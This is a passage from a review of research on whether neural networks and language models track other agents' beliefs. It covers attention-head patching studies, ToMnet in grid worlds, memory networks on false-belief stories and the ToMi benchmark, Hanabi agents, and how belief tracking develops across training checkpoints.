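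Sahin and colleagues tested how general this mechanism is with the false-photograph task that Bloom and German discussed. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and then Bob moves it to Juniper Lane. The question is where Alice will go to find the truck. In the photograph version, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before Bob moves it, and the question is where the picture shows it. The answer is Elm Avenue both times, but the photograph version doesn't require reasoning about a mind.

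Each version has a control in which the answer is Juniper Lane, because Alice watches the move or the photographer takes the picture afterward. If a model had a mechanism specific to beliefs, one would expect it to use different attention heads for Alice and for the photograph.

A third version replaces the story with a few lines of Python:

```
a = ['D', 'R', '8', 'G', 'X', 'D']
b = a.copy()
a[1] = 'S'
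```

Here `b` is a copy of the list made before the change, so `b[1]` is still `'R'`. If the second line were `b = a`, `b` would be another name for the same list, and `b[1]` would be `'S'`. The copy resembles Alice's outdated belief, and the shared list resembles a belief she updates by watching the truck move.

In an ordinary test, the right answer changes whenever a belief goes from true to false. The researchers separated these changes by also varying the places in the stories. In some pairs of prompts, the belief, photograph or list went from outdated to up to date while the answer stayed the same. In others, only the answer changed, and in the rest both changed. The researchers then patched each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one at a time, at the last token of the prompt, and measured how far each patch shifted the model's preference between the two possible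 answers.

The heads that responded to an outdated belief were mostly in layers 29 to 35. The researchers call this divergence detection, because the belief has diverged from the state of the world. The heads that responded to a change of answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. These retrieval heads also fetched answers to simple questions about where something was, in stories with no belief or photograph.

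If the two groups do separate jobs, their effects should add up. For each of the 1,920 heads, the researchers added together its effect when only the status changed and its effect when only the answer changed. These sums had a correlation of 0.98 with the heads' effects when both changed, compared with 0.81 for the status effects alone and 0.72 for the answer effects alone. The result was similar in Gemma-2-27B-it, an open model from Google.

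Most heads have almost no effect and a few dozen determine the result, which makes a correlation this high easier to get. But when the researchers shuffled the heads within each layer, the correlation never exceeded 0.45 (with negative effects set to zero), so the match depends on the particular heads. This is good evidence that the model combines two separable operations, but by itself it doesn't show whether either operation is specific to beliefs.

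The pattern of divergence-detecting heads for beliefs had a correlation of 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and 0.87 with the one for code, so largely the same heads detect divergence in all three tasks. The steering experiment described earlier, in which directions from photographs and code shifted answers about beliefs, used 22 of these heads. The researchers also tested the directions on photograph and code prompts. The table compares the size of each effect with that of a direction taken from the task being tested.

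| Task tested | Direction from beliefs (%) | Direction from photographs (%) | Direction from code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100 | 111 | 75 |
| Photographs | 68 | 100 | 23 |
| Python code | 36 | 39 | 100 |

Transfer to and from code was mostly weaker than transfer between beliefs and photographs, so the signal is shared across tasks but not identical. Assigning the same directions to the wrong heads had almost no effect.

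### How the signal affects the answer

Sahin and colleagues propose that the divergence signal determines where the retrieval heads attend. When Alice's belief is false, these heads attend more to the old location than to the new one. The researchers computed the average difference in activations between false-belief and true-belief stories. When they subtracted it in false-belief stories, just before the layers with the retrieval heads, the heads attended more to the new location. Adding it in true-belief stories shifted their attention to the old one.

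This redirection rarely changed the final answer on false-belief stories. The model chose the new location in only 5% of them, and its accuracy fell from 97% to 94%, a drop that some of the control directions also caused. On true-belief stories, it chose the old location 31% of the time. The redirection affected the model's preferences more clearly than its choices. Restoring the retrieval heads' original queries reversed 21% of the shift in preference on false-belief stories and 58% on true-belief ones. So the signal works partly by directing these heads, but the model must also have other routes to the answer.

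Another problem is that the stories always mention the outdated place first, so a head that responds to the answer coming first would look just like one that detects an outdated belief. Trott and colleagues avoided this by testing stories with both orders. Sahin and colleagues checked it only in code, where they could vary an item's position separately from whether the list was a copy. The heads' outputs in code depended much more on whether the list was a copy than on any position. In another check, patches had nearly the same effect when the answer was in the same position in both programs. This makes position a less likely explanation, but patching belief stories with the order reversed would test it more directly.

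Further tests with code suggest the signal is quite coarse. The heads distinguished a copied list from a shared one even when the relevant item was the same in both. If the same holds for stories, the signal would indicate that Alice's information is out of date in general, not that she is wrong about the truck.

Sahin and colleagues suggest that their account and the lookback account describe parts of one process. The divergence signal would determine whether the model needs the stored value or the current one, and a lookback would then find the right word. This is plausible, since both groups studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but nobody has yet tested the two accounts together.

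### Separate heads for belief and fact

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) reports what looks like a more specialised arrangement. The paper's AI system, also called Mechanist, plans and runs experiments on the inner workings of models. One of its studies used prompts stating that James believes something false, such as that the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles instead of New Jersey. The model then had to complete a sentence about either where the final is or where James thinks it is. The researchers call the ability to give the fact despite James's belief "personal belief", meaning the model's own, and the ability to report his view "attributed belief".

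Mechanist estimated which attention heads mattered most for each kind of answer, leaving out those that were important for recalling facts in general. It then set the output of the selected heads to zero. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, this gave the following results:

| Heads removed | Accuracy on what James thinks (%) | Accuracy on reality (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 85 | about 78 |
| One "attributed belief" head | 34 | 71 |
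| Three "personal belief" heads | 100 | 21 |

Removing random heads had little effect, and the model's ability to predict ordinary text barely changed. Mechanist also found such heads in models from the OLMo and Qwen2.5 families, although in larger models giving the fact was spread over more of these heads.

The scores of 34% and 21% are well below the 50% that guessing would give. The model usually gives the fact when asked what James thinks if the "attributed belief" head is removed, and usually gives James's view when asked about reality if the other three heads are removed. The "attributed belief" head therefore seems to push the answer toward James's view, while the other three push it toward the fact.

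The model could produce these answers without understanding belief. The prompt states what James thinks, so the model can report it by copying the end of the previous sentence. To give the fact, it has to recall something it learned in training instead of copying. One head that promotes copying and three that oppose it would produce the same results. In the two smallest Qwen2.5 models tested, the "attributed belief" head is in the first layer, where heads have little information beyond the individual words. That fits the copying explanation better than reasoning about James.

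Mechanist also strengthened whichever heads suited the question. This raised accuracy on new facts by 8.8 percentage points in Pythia-1B, while a hint in the prompt raised it by 3.1. The largest gain from strengthening heads, 15.3 points, was in Pythia-410M, the only model where Mechanist could not locate the heads cleanly. The intervention is therefore useful, but its success is weak evidence that the heads do what their names suggest.

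These results are compatible with those of Sahin and colleagues because the two studies made different comparisons. Wang and colleagues compared answers about beliefs with answers about facts, while Sahin and colleagues compared beliefs with other things that can be out of date. A model could use different heads for beliefs and facts and still use the same ones for beliefs and photographs.

### Damaging a small number of weights

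Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the weights that theory-of-mind scores depend on. For each weight, they estimated how much a small change would affect the model's answers to stories like Kosinski's. They selected the most sensitive weights, excluded those that were also important for ordinary text, and set the remaining selected weights to the average of the other weights in the same matrix. Changing at most 0.003% of Llama-3-8B's weights in this way lowered its average score on Kosinski's tasks from 62% to 49%, while random changes had no such effect.

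These tasks include true-belief controls, so we can check whether the damage is specific to beliefs. The table covers stories about a mislabelled container and compares those where the character believes the label with those where someone tells the character the truth.

| Model | False belief (%) | Character knows the truth (%) | Average over all tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 66 → 32 | 94.5 → 81.5 | 61.7 → 49.0 |
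| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 87.5 → 96 | 89.5 → 66.5 | 60.8 → 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18.5 → 54.5 | 77 → 40 | 38.3 → 38.1 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 74 → 73 | 93 → 90 | 61.8 → 63.4 |

If the weights stored or processed false beliefs, damaging them should lower the false-belief scores and leave the controls mostly unchanged. Llama-3-8B comes closest to this pattern, but its control score also falls. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the false-belief score rises and the control score falls, so the damaged models more often answer as if the character were mistaken.

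The damage also hurt abilities unrelated to beliefs, making most of the models worse at repeating a passage of text exactly and at MMLU, the broad test of knowledge. Wu and colleagues trace this to rotary position encoding, which represents word order by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on the word's position. The match between a query and a key then reflects how far apart their words are. The sensitive weights had their largest effects in the matrices that produce queries and keys. Attention heads usually give much of their attention to the first token of the text, and damaging these weights disturbed that pattern too. The researchers found no weights with the same effect in Jamba, which doesn't use rotary encoding.

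The results show that the test scores depend on the patterns models use for tracking words' positions and relationships. In a news release from Stevens Institute of Technology, the researcher Denghui Zhang says that models use these patterns "to form internal 'beliefs' and make social inferences". But a model that has trouble matching words across a text will do poorly on almost any story, including one about a character who knows the truth. The lookback mechanism also depends on matching queries with keys, so damaging these weights may well disrupt it, but this study didn't test that.

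The reported effect sizes are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried about 25 amounts of damage for each model and reported the one that lowered the theory-of-mind score the most.

### General parts or a mechanism for beliefs

If a model answers the Maxi question by detecting that something is out of date and retrieving the old value, and would answer a question about an outdated photograph the same way, does it represent Maxi's belief?

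One argument that a language model does track beliefs is that a mechanism can record beliefs even if it has other uses. The early robots that kept a separate database for each person could have used the same software to list spare parts. The databases recorded beliefs because each was kept for one person, changed when that person saw something, and was used to predict what that person would do. A language model might likewise build a record of Maxi's belief from general parts. The lookback results support this, since they show a model binding information to a particular character and updating its record of what that character knows based on what the character can observe.

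The generality of the parts also makes it less likely that models merely reproduce familiar stories, since heads that respond to copied lists in Python are unlikely to just encode a memorized Sally and Anne story. Sahin and colleagues make this argument but accept that a very abstract template could still explain their results, because their prompts all have the same simple structure.

The opposing argument is that a belief is more than an outdated record. A photograph of the truck on Elm Avenue correctly shows where the truck was, whereas Alice's belief is about where the truck is now, so it can be mistaken. Her belief would change if someone phoned to tell her the truck had moved, and it combines with her wish for tacos to determine where she goes. A signal that means "use the old value" has none of these properties.

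Research on people gives some reason to expect a more specialised mechanism. A brain region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more strongly to stories about false beliefs than to matched stories about false photographs. Many neuroscientists take this as evidence of machinery dedicated to thinking about minds, although others dispute it. If people do have such machinery, the models solve the task differently from people. That alone wouldn't mean the models fail to represent beliefs, since a robot's database can represent beliefs without resembling a brain.

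The more serious objection is that the signal doesn't identify whose belief is out of date, which also limits what the probes for Noor's belief can show. If Alice and Bob each missed a different move, the model could not use a general signal that something is out of date to determine whose old value to fetch. The lookback studies show how a model can keep track of who holds which belief, but mainly in stories where every belief is true, while the divergence study covers false beliefs but never two people who hold different ones. Nobody has yet traced how a model tracks both whose belief it is and whether it is out of date in the same story.

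Sahin and colleagues list this as future work, along with beliefs that change several times and beliefs about other people's beliefs. They don't rule out that the model also has circuits specific to beliefs, since not finding any in a few simple tasks doesn't show that none exist. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the states they found count as beliefs.

A suitable test would use a story in which Alice believes the truck is in one outdated location, Bob believes it is in another, and a photograph shows it in a third. Researchers could then try to patch only the location linked to Alice's belief. If the model changed its answer about where Alice will look, but not its answers about Bob, the photograph or the truck's real location, it would have a record of her belief in the causal sense, even if it also used the same heads for other things.

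The result would still apply only to models whose weights researchers can download. The models in these patching experiments are mostly mid-sized, with 7 to 70 billion weights, and even the largest, Llama-3.1-405B, dates from 2024. None writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. In models that do, the attention heads that matter for the final word might be those that attend to the written reasoning.

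## Networks trained on other agents' behaviour

Some neural networks learn about other agents by predicting what those agents do, answering questions about short artificial stories, or playing games with partners, rather than by reading large amounts of text. Researchers choose everything such a network learns from, so it is easier than with a language model to tell how much of its belief tracking they built in.

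### An observer for grid worlds

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, introduced ToMnet, a network that watches agents move around a grid of 11 by 11 squares. The grid contains walls and four coloured objects, and an episode ends when the agent takes an object. In inverse planning, a programmer writes the model of how agents choose. ToMnet has to learn one from examples, using three parts:

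- The *character net* reads the agent's past episodes and produces a list of numbers meant to capture lasting traits, such as its favourite object.
- The *mental state net* reads what has happened so far in the current episode and produces another set of numbers.
- The *prediction net* combines both with the present state of the grid. It predicts the agent's next move, the objects it will take and the squares where it will spend time.

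Training adjusts all three parts together to improve the predictions. The researchers named each part for what they hoped it would do, but nothing in the training requires the mental state net to represent a belief.

The simplest agents moved at random, each with its own fixed probabilities for five actions. Suppose an observer sees one move left once. If most agents in the population repeat a single action, Bayes' rule raises the probability of another move left from 20% to about 96%. If each agent's actions vary much more, the probability rises only to 25%. ToMnet learned to approximate the right calculation for whichever population it trained on.

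Later agents were themselves neural networks, trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For unfamiliar agents, the full ToMnet gave the move an agent actually made a probability of about 48% (the geometric mean), compared with 33% for a version without the character and mental state nets. Adding either net alone improved the predictions, but adding both improved them most. Training ToMnet took two million batches of 16 examples.

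### When objects move out of sight

To create false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues gave the agents a memory but let them see only a small window around themselves, at first 5 by 5 squares. ToMnet's input showed the whole grid but not the edges of the window. Each agent had to reach a marked square before taking its favourite object. When it stepped on that square, there was a 10% chance that the four objects would instantly swap places. If this happened outside the window, the agent's next move didn't change, because it couldn't see the swap.

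The researchers then set up a version of the Sally-Anne test. An agent passed its favourite object on the way to the marked square, and the objects either swapped places or stayed where they were. If the object's old place was within two squares of the agent, a swap made the agent much less likely to turn back towards it. If it was farther away, the swap made no difference. ToMnet predicted this pattern, although its input included every swap.

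In randomly generated mazes, ToMnet distinguished object swaps inside an agent's window of vision from those outside it, but imprecisely, as it predicted that swaps somewhat beyond the window would have some effect on the agent's behaviour. When an agent had not seen a swap, ToMnet correctly predicted that it would change course later, after finding the object gone. When the agents' windows ranged from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 squares, ToMnet used their past behaviour to estimate how far each could see.

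The researchers were most surprised that the pattern hardly changed when they trained ToMnet only on episodes without swaps, in which no agent walked towards an object that was no longer there. They conclude that a network can learn that agents act on their own, possibly mistaken, picture of the world just from the behaviour of competent agents with a limited view.

A simpler explanation is that ToMnet learned about distance, not about what agents see. The test compares its predictions with and without a swap, so a network that ignores distant objects when predicting the next move would make the same prediction in both cases and pass. It could learn to do this without training on any swaps. To predict the later change of course, it would need to learn only that distant objects affect later moves. In these grids, an agent sees whatever is near it and nothing else, so the test can't separate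 the effect of visibility from that of distance. A network that had learned a gradual effect of distance would also be expected to produce the blurred boundary. A world with closed doors, like the one in GridToM, would test whether ToMnet had learned about seeing or only about distance.

### Predicted moves and reported beliefs

So far ToMnet could predict only behaviour. In a separate experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues added an output for beliefs and trained it on labels from the agents themselves. Each agent had an extra output that gave, for each object, a probability for each of the 121 squares and for the object being absent. The agents had been trained to match these reports to the objects' true locations, but they could base them only on what they had seen.

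ToMnet learned to predict the agents' reported beliefs from their behaviour. It predicted that a swap would change an agent's reported belief if the agent could see it, but not otherwise. It also predicted that agents with smaller fields of view would be more prone to false beliefs.

Unlike the result about behaviour, this result shows that a network can learn to state beliefs if somebody supplies the right answers during training. The researchers doubt that the method will scale in this form, because an observer of people cannot directly access their beliefs, and nobody can train an output for every possible belief. The agents' reports were also a by-product of their memory and did not guide their moves, so ToMnet learned what an agent would report, which may differ from the information the agent acted on.

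Beliefs were also partly built into the experiment on behaviour. The agents' training included estimating where objects were, which may have encouraged them to remember locations. ToMnet did not receive those estimates, but it observed agents whose training had given them something like beliefs.

### Networks that look up sentences

Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths (2017) used written stories in *How Can Memory-Augmented Neural Networks Pass a False-Belief Task?*. They tested a memory network, which stores the sentences of a story and weights each one by how well it matches the question, much as an attention head weights earlier words. The network's designers built in the memory and the lookup method, but nothing about people or beliefs.

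The training stories followed three templates. In the first, an action led to a stated belief, as when Sally puts milk in the pantry and the question is where she believes it is. In the second, a stated belief led to an action. In the third, an action led to another action without any mention of the belief connecting them, as in the usual false-belief task. If the network had learned how actions and beliefs cause each other, it should have been able to combine the first two templates and pass a test based on the third.

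After training on stories in which stated beliefs led to actions, the network passed the false-belief test but failed the true-belief control. It seemed to have learned to find the sentence that mentioned Sally and a container, which gives the wrong answer when Sally sees Anne move the milk. Even when the training stories had the same form as the test, its median accuracy was only about 55%.

Grant and colleagues then gave the network a separate memory for each character, plus one for an observer who sees everything. They also labelled each sentence with the characters who observed it, so that Sally's memory left out whatever happened while she was away. The network had to learn only which memory to use. These changes improved its scores, which were nearly perfect when it was trained on all three templates. On false-belief stories, it relied mostly on Sally's memory.

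The network's separate records resemble the databases that early robots kept for each person. The network learned to use these records but not to create them. The researchers supplied the information about who saw what, which Bolander's first formalisation also took as given.

In *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018) made a larger set of stories with second-order beliefs and questions about where the object was at first and where it really was. Four kinds of network, including the one with separate memories, had versions that answered every question correctly when each story stood alone. When several stories ran together, a network that compares sentences in pairs had the best average, 94.3%, but adding irrelevant sentences lowered its score to 76.8%. The network with separate memories lost the least accuracy, falling from 91.1% to 87.4%.

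The researchers concluded that the networks could not keep track of inconsistent states of the world. All four networks also made errors about where the object had been at the beginning, so the difficulty was not specific to beliefs. Much of the difficulty came from the length of the text. When the researchers cut the memory network's storage from 50 sentences to 10, so that it held at most two stories, its accuracy on the hardest false-belief question rose from 5.1% to 97.5%.

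### Right answers without the characters

The memory network often did better on second-order questions than on first-order ones, the opposite of what psychologists find in people. Burns, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Attention to Reveal Shortcomings in Memory Models*, examined which sentences it gave most weight to. There were three types of story:

| What happens | Where will Sally look? | Where does Anne think Sally will look? |
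|---|---|---|
| Sally watches the move | new place | new place |
| Sally leaves before the move | old place | old place |
| Sally leaves, then returns and sees the object after Anne has gone | new place | old place |

To answer the second-order question, the network only has to detect whether the story contains the word "exited". To answer the first-order question, it must also distinguish between the last two types of story, which both contain that word. When the researchers changed the answers so that these two types had the same one, the network learned the first-order question too. It was probably sorting stories into types instead of tracking what Sally saw.

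Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, showed that sorting was enough to solve the whole set by writing a short program that got every question right without using any information about the characters. To answer where Sally will look, the program finds the last departure after the story first gives the object's location, and names where the object was just before that departure. If nobody left, it names the object's latest location. This works for all three types of story, but only because the same character always leaves at the same point. If Anne left instead of Sally, the program would give the same answer.

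Le and colleagues also got higher scores than Nematzadeh's group from the same kinds of network, perhaps because they tuned them more thoroughly. Their memory network answered 98.6% of the first-order questions correctly even when stories ran together, and most of its remaining errors concerned the object's original place. The networks could do well on these stories, but high scores were no longer good evidence that they tracked beliefs.

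Le and colleagues created ToMi, a set of stories and questions that later researchers used to test language models. They generated all types of story with the same random procedure, shuffled the order of events, and added unrelated characters, places and remarks. They asked six questions about each story, including where each of two characters would look, and gave credit for a story only if all six answers were right. The labels came from a hand-coded tracker in the story generator, which recorded every character's beliefs.

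| System | Average over questions (%) | All six right (%) | First-order false belief (%) | Second-order false belief (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that ignores the characters | 77.5 | 36.5 | | |
| Memory network | 77.2 | 44.3 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
| Relation network, which compares pairs of sentences | 86.0 | 57.4 | 10.4 | 17.8 |
| Recurrent entity network, which updates a record for each entity | 90.6 | 66.8 | 55.0 | 36.6 |

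The relation network averaged 86% but failed almost completely on questions about false beliefs. It scored 96.4% on first-order questions that did not involve a false belief. It answered like a child who considers only what is true in the story, even though its training included the right answers to belief questions. The recurrent entity network, which was designed to update information about each person and object as the story unfolds, did best on false beliefs.

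Random generation makes shortcuts harder to find but doesn't rule them out. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) proposes asking an advanced language model to look for them, and reports that this finds about 80% of the simple ones. The paper also measures how strongly individual words are associated with particular answers.

### Playing Hanabi

Tracking beliefs has a more practical use for a network that has to work with a partner. Researchers often study this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. The team has to play cards in the right order, and players can tell someone about her hand only by using one of a limited number of hints.

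A good hint depends on what the partner already knows. *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (2026) also describes positions that require second-order reasoning, in which a player must work out what her partner thinks she knows before she can tell whether a hint means "play this card now".

An explicit belief calculation treats a hint as evidence about why the partner gave it. Suppose you know that your card is either a red 1, which you could play now, or a red 3, which you could not. The deck has three red 1s and two red 3s, and you can't see any of them elsewhere, so the card is a 1 with probability 0.6. Your partner then tells you that the card is red. You already knew that, so the only new information is that she chose to give this hint. If she would do so 80% of the time for a card you can play and 20% of the time for one you can't, the probability that the card is a 1 rises to 0.48 /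 (0.48 + 0.08), or about 0.86.

The Bayesian Action Decoder, a Hanabi system from 2019, has a built-in procedure for calculating the probabilities of the hidden cards from the information all players share. After each move, it updates these probabilities using the moving player's rule for choosing moves. Since every player can do the same calculation, each can work out what the others will conclude from a move. The network still has to learn which moves to make, which determines what a hint will mean.

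An agent trained on reward alone receives its own view of the game and a score for the team. It can remember hints and learn what usually follows them, but it isn't explicitly trained to represent what its partner knows. Gelpí and colleagues cite four studies, from 2019 to 2023, in which adding explicit belief models improved play in cooperative or competitive games. This suggests that the agents had not learned an equally good substitute from reward alone. The results don't show whether those agents represented beliefs badly or not at all.

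High scores in Hanabi don't show whether agents track what their partners know, because agents that train together can develop a private code. For example, "red" might come to mean "play your leftmost card". Both agents can follow this code without representing what the other knows, but it will fail with a partner who has learned a different one. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) presents R3D2, an agent that uses a more flexible description of the game. Versions of R3D2 trained with different numbers of players could play together even though they had learned different strategies. This makes a purely private code less likely, but R3D2 may instead have learned conventions general enough to work with many partners.

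Other improvements are just as hard to interpret. In work published in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, researchers raised Hanabi scores by adding rewards for exploration and rewards that the agents learned themselves. They say they would need to analyse the learned rewards to know why this helped.

An agent built on a language model provides more direct evidence. *ToM2Vec* (October 2026) trains an agent to represent its partner as a set of learned numerical tokens. In the cooking game Overcooked, these tokens raised the agent's score by an average of 17.3 points when it played with GPT-5.4, although it had trained only with the small model Qwen3-8B. *ToM2Vec* also tests whether the tokens carry information about the particular partner. Tokens derived from the partner's real situation predicted its written reasoning better than tokens derived from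 an altered kitchen or a hostile intention. The tokens also helped on Sally-Anne stories. But the language model had already learned from text about people, so these results do not show that cooperation alone can produce belief tracking.

### The shortcut objection

Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that a task does not teach theory of mind just because people would use theory of mind to solve it. Reinforcement learning trains an agent only to get more reward, so if a simpler rule earns the reward, the agent can learn that rule instead.

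In one example from their own earlier work, a subordinate agent learned to take food only when a dominant agent couldn't see it, as chimpanzees do in a similar experiment. This looks like perspective-taking, but the agent could have relied on the dominant agent's position, direction and distance from the food. They suggest that ToMnet could also have used positions and distances, and that Hanabi agents could exploit statistical regularities. They stress that they have not shown that the agents used these shortcuts.

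Not every such rule is clearly a shortcut. Using someone's position and direction to check whether food is in front of her is a reasonable way to work out what she can see. Bolander's observation rule is simple too. To judge a rule, we need to know whether its result stays correct when the situation changes, for example when a wall stands between her and the food, and whether the agent can use that result for anything besides this one decision.

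The evidence for the objection is strongest for the story networks. Le and colleagues wrote out a shortcut that works, Burns and colleagues found signs that a network used something similar, and accuracy on false beliefs fell sharply on ToMi, where the regularities were removed. For ToMnet, the objection is a plausible alternative that the published tests can't rule out.

Aru and colleagues recommend training agents in open-ended worlds with many tasks and partners, where a narrow rule would stop working. They don't expect this to be enough by itself. People may also need built-in tendencies, such as attending to faces and to where others are looking, and children seem to need language to understand false beliefs. The ToMi results fit this caution, since the networks did not learn to track beliefs reliably even though a rule that ignored the characters could not answer every question correctly.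 A network that Grant and colleagues supplied with information about who had observed each sentence did much better on their simpler stories, but Le and colleagues did not test it on ToMi.

Aru and colleagues suggest finding out what an agent has learned by using probes to look for the relevant information and then removing the part of the network that holds it. They noted in 2022 that most research on theory of mind in deep learning had not looked inside the networks. In Hanabi, the agent sees every hint, so a probe that detects that the partner has heard "red" may find only a stored hint. A more informative probe would look for something that no hint states but that the partner can work out from several hints and the cards she sees. If removing that information made the agent give hints its partner didn't need, while the rest of its play stayed the same, this would be good evidence that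 the agent had been using a record of what its partner knows.

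## When belief tracking appears as language models are trained

ToMnet and the story networks learned only from examples that their researchers chose. Nobody picks every example for a language model, which learns from trillions of words, and its finished weights don't show when it acquired an ability. But a few developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved at different points in training. Researchers can test every checkpoint on the same false-belief stories and see when the answers start to depend on what a character saw.

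### Size, text and time

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (June 2026) did this with three OLMo 2 models and four from an older family, Pythia. They used the same balanced set of 192 stories as Trott's and Kouwenhoven's groups. The two families come in similar sizes, but OLMo 2's developers trained their models on more than ten times as much text.

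The figures below are calculated from the study's accuracy scores, averaged over each model's checkpoints. As before, the difference between the two kinds of story measures how much a model takes account of what the character saw.

| Model | Training text (tokens) | Prefers old place, character missed the move (%) | Prefers old place, character saw it (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
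| Pythia 1B | 0.3 trillion | 49.1 | 47.3 | 1.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.3 trillion | 39.5 | 41.5 | −2.0 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.3 trillion | 34.3 | 35.9 | −1.6 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4 trillion | 46.8 | 46.9 | −0.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.9 trillion | 45.1 | 38.8 | 6.3 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5 trillion | 48.5 | 35.8 | 12.7 |

Only the two larger OLMo 2 models show a clear effect. The smallest OLMo 2 model was trained on as much text as the 7B model, and Pythia 12B is almost as large as OLMo 2 13B, but neither was sensitive to what the character saw. Rivière and colleagues conclude that a model needs both size and a lot of text. The comparison with Pythia doesn't isolate the amount of text, because the two families also differ in design and in the kind of text their developers chose. The checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B are better evidence, since the model's size and design stayed the same while the amount of text grew. Its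 difference averaged 12.7 points over all checkpoints, but was about 28 points at the end of the main phase of pretraining, based on the scores that Kouwenhoven and colleagues report.

Kouwenhoven's group also tested OLMo 2 7B on BLiMP, a benchmark that covers 67 grammatical phenomena, and found that the model learned grammar much sooner. It scored above 80% on BLiMP within its first 25 billion training tokens, but needed 300 to 500 billion, roughly a tenth of the total, to rise above chance on the belief stories. Its grammar scores then held steady, while its belief scores kept going up and down.

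Rivière and colleagues describe the ability as emerging late, which seems to conflict with its appearing a tenth of the way through training. Part of the difference is that they spaced their checkpoints by ratio. If each checkpoint comes after twice as much text as the previous one, a tenth of the way through is only about three checkpoints from the end. The models also differ, and the clearest changes in OLMo 2 13B did come near the end of the main phase.

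Post-training helped OLMo 2 13B most with false-belief stories that end in an action verb, such as "David goes to get the wine from the…". These are the hardest to get right by accident, because a model that answers with the wine's real location will fail, and the sentence doesn't contain "thinks", the word that pushes models towards the old location. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that post-training made little difference to this model's accuracy on true beliefs, so the gain wasn't just a stronger tendency to answer with the old location. But in OLMo 2 32B, accuracy on true beliefs dropped markedly after post-training.

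### Facts about the scene

In one story, David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. To track where David believes the wine is, a model presumably also has to track where it actually is. Rivière and colleagues therefore added sentences for the model to complete about the facts of the story: where the wine was at the start and at the end, who put it in the garage, and who moved it to the fridge.

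OLMo 2 13B mostly learned to answer questions about both locations and who moved the object before it learned to answer questions about beliefs, and its final scores on the former were higher. We would expect this order if following the scene helps a model follow beliefs, but easier questions would tend to come first anyway.

The model did not learn to identify who had put the object in its original place. It favoured Marta over David throughout training, and the final checkpoint still did so when the researchers worded the two questions about people almost identically. This is strange because the model can often predict where David will look, and he will look in the garage because he put the wine there.

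Even more oddly, OLMo 2 13B tended to favour the old place when the researchers changed only the name in the last sentence, to "Marta thinks the wine is in the…". Marta moved the wine herself, so she always knows where it is. The model favoured the old place more strongly when David had missed the move, although what David saw does not affect what Marta knows. By the study's estimates, David's absence multiplied the odds of the old place by about 2.5, and the word "thinks" multiplied them by about nine.

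A model that kept a separate record for each person shouldn't do this. The result fits better with a general signal that somebody's information is out of date, like the one Sahin and colleagues traced in another model. But the wording of the stories also partly explains the result. In the second-to-last sentence, David still comes home and wants the wine, so a model might keep making its prediction about David despite the changed name. Testing a version where that sentence is about Marta would show how much this matters.

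### Gradual improvement or a sudden jump

Pang and colleagues took a sudden jump in scores between generations of models as a sign that developers had trained for the test, but scores can also jump when the underlying change is smooth. Suppose the probability that a model gives the object's old location in false-belief stories rises steadily from 45% to 55%. If researchers count the more probable location as the model's answer, accuracy can go from near zero to near 100% as the probability passes 50%.

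All-or-nothing scoring has a similar effect. Each of Kosinski's tasks requires 16 correct completions, so a model with independent errors would solve 19% of the tasks if it got 90% of completions right, and 44% if it got 95% right.

Two of OLMo 2 13B's scores changed abruptly near the end of the main phase of pretraining. Accuracy on false-belief stories with an action verb rose above chance, and accuracy on true-belief stories with "thinks" fell below it at about the same time. The old place is the right answer in those false-belief stories but the wrong one in the true-belief stories, so a single shift towards old places could have produced both changes without any improvement in tracking who saw what. The changes may also have been less abrupt than they appear, because the last few checkpoints are much further apart than the early ones and a gradual change between them would look like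 a jump.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested every available checkpoint from the main training phase of OLMo 2 7B and found considerable swings around the general trend, so a jump from one checkpoint to the next means little by itself. The evidence so far suggests that belief tracking develops unevenly more than it appears at a single moment. Training the same model several times from different random starting weights would show which changes recur.

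### Rewarding right answers about beliefs

Developers can also train a model on belief questions directly, using the same kind of reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ToM-RL*, applied this to small models from the Qwen2.5 family. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. A response earned 1 point for the required format and 2 for the right answer, and lost the same amounts for getting them wrong. The training method, GRPO, then compares each response's reward *r<sub>i</sub>* with the rest of its group:

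weight of response *i* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If all 16 responses have the right format and four have the right answer, those four earn 3 points each and the others −1. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is √3, so each right response gets a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes responses with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. The calculation does not include whether the reasoning kept track of anybody's beliefs.

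The training set had 3,200 questions. Most came from the generator for Hi-ToM, a benchmark of stories in which people enter a room, move an object and leave. Its questions go up to the fourth order ("Where does Gracie think William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks the tomato is?"). Lu and colleagues left the fourth-order questions out of training, but their best model, with 7 billion weights, still improved from 17.8% to 94.5% on them. GPT-4o scored 46.2%. The model also improved from 54.9% to 81.1% on ToMi, another benchmark. They concluded that reinforcement learning "unlocks" theory of mind in small models.

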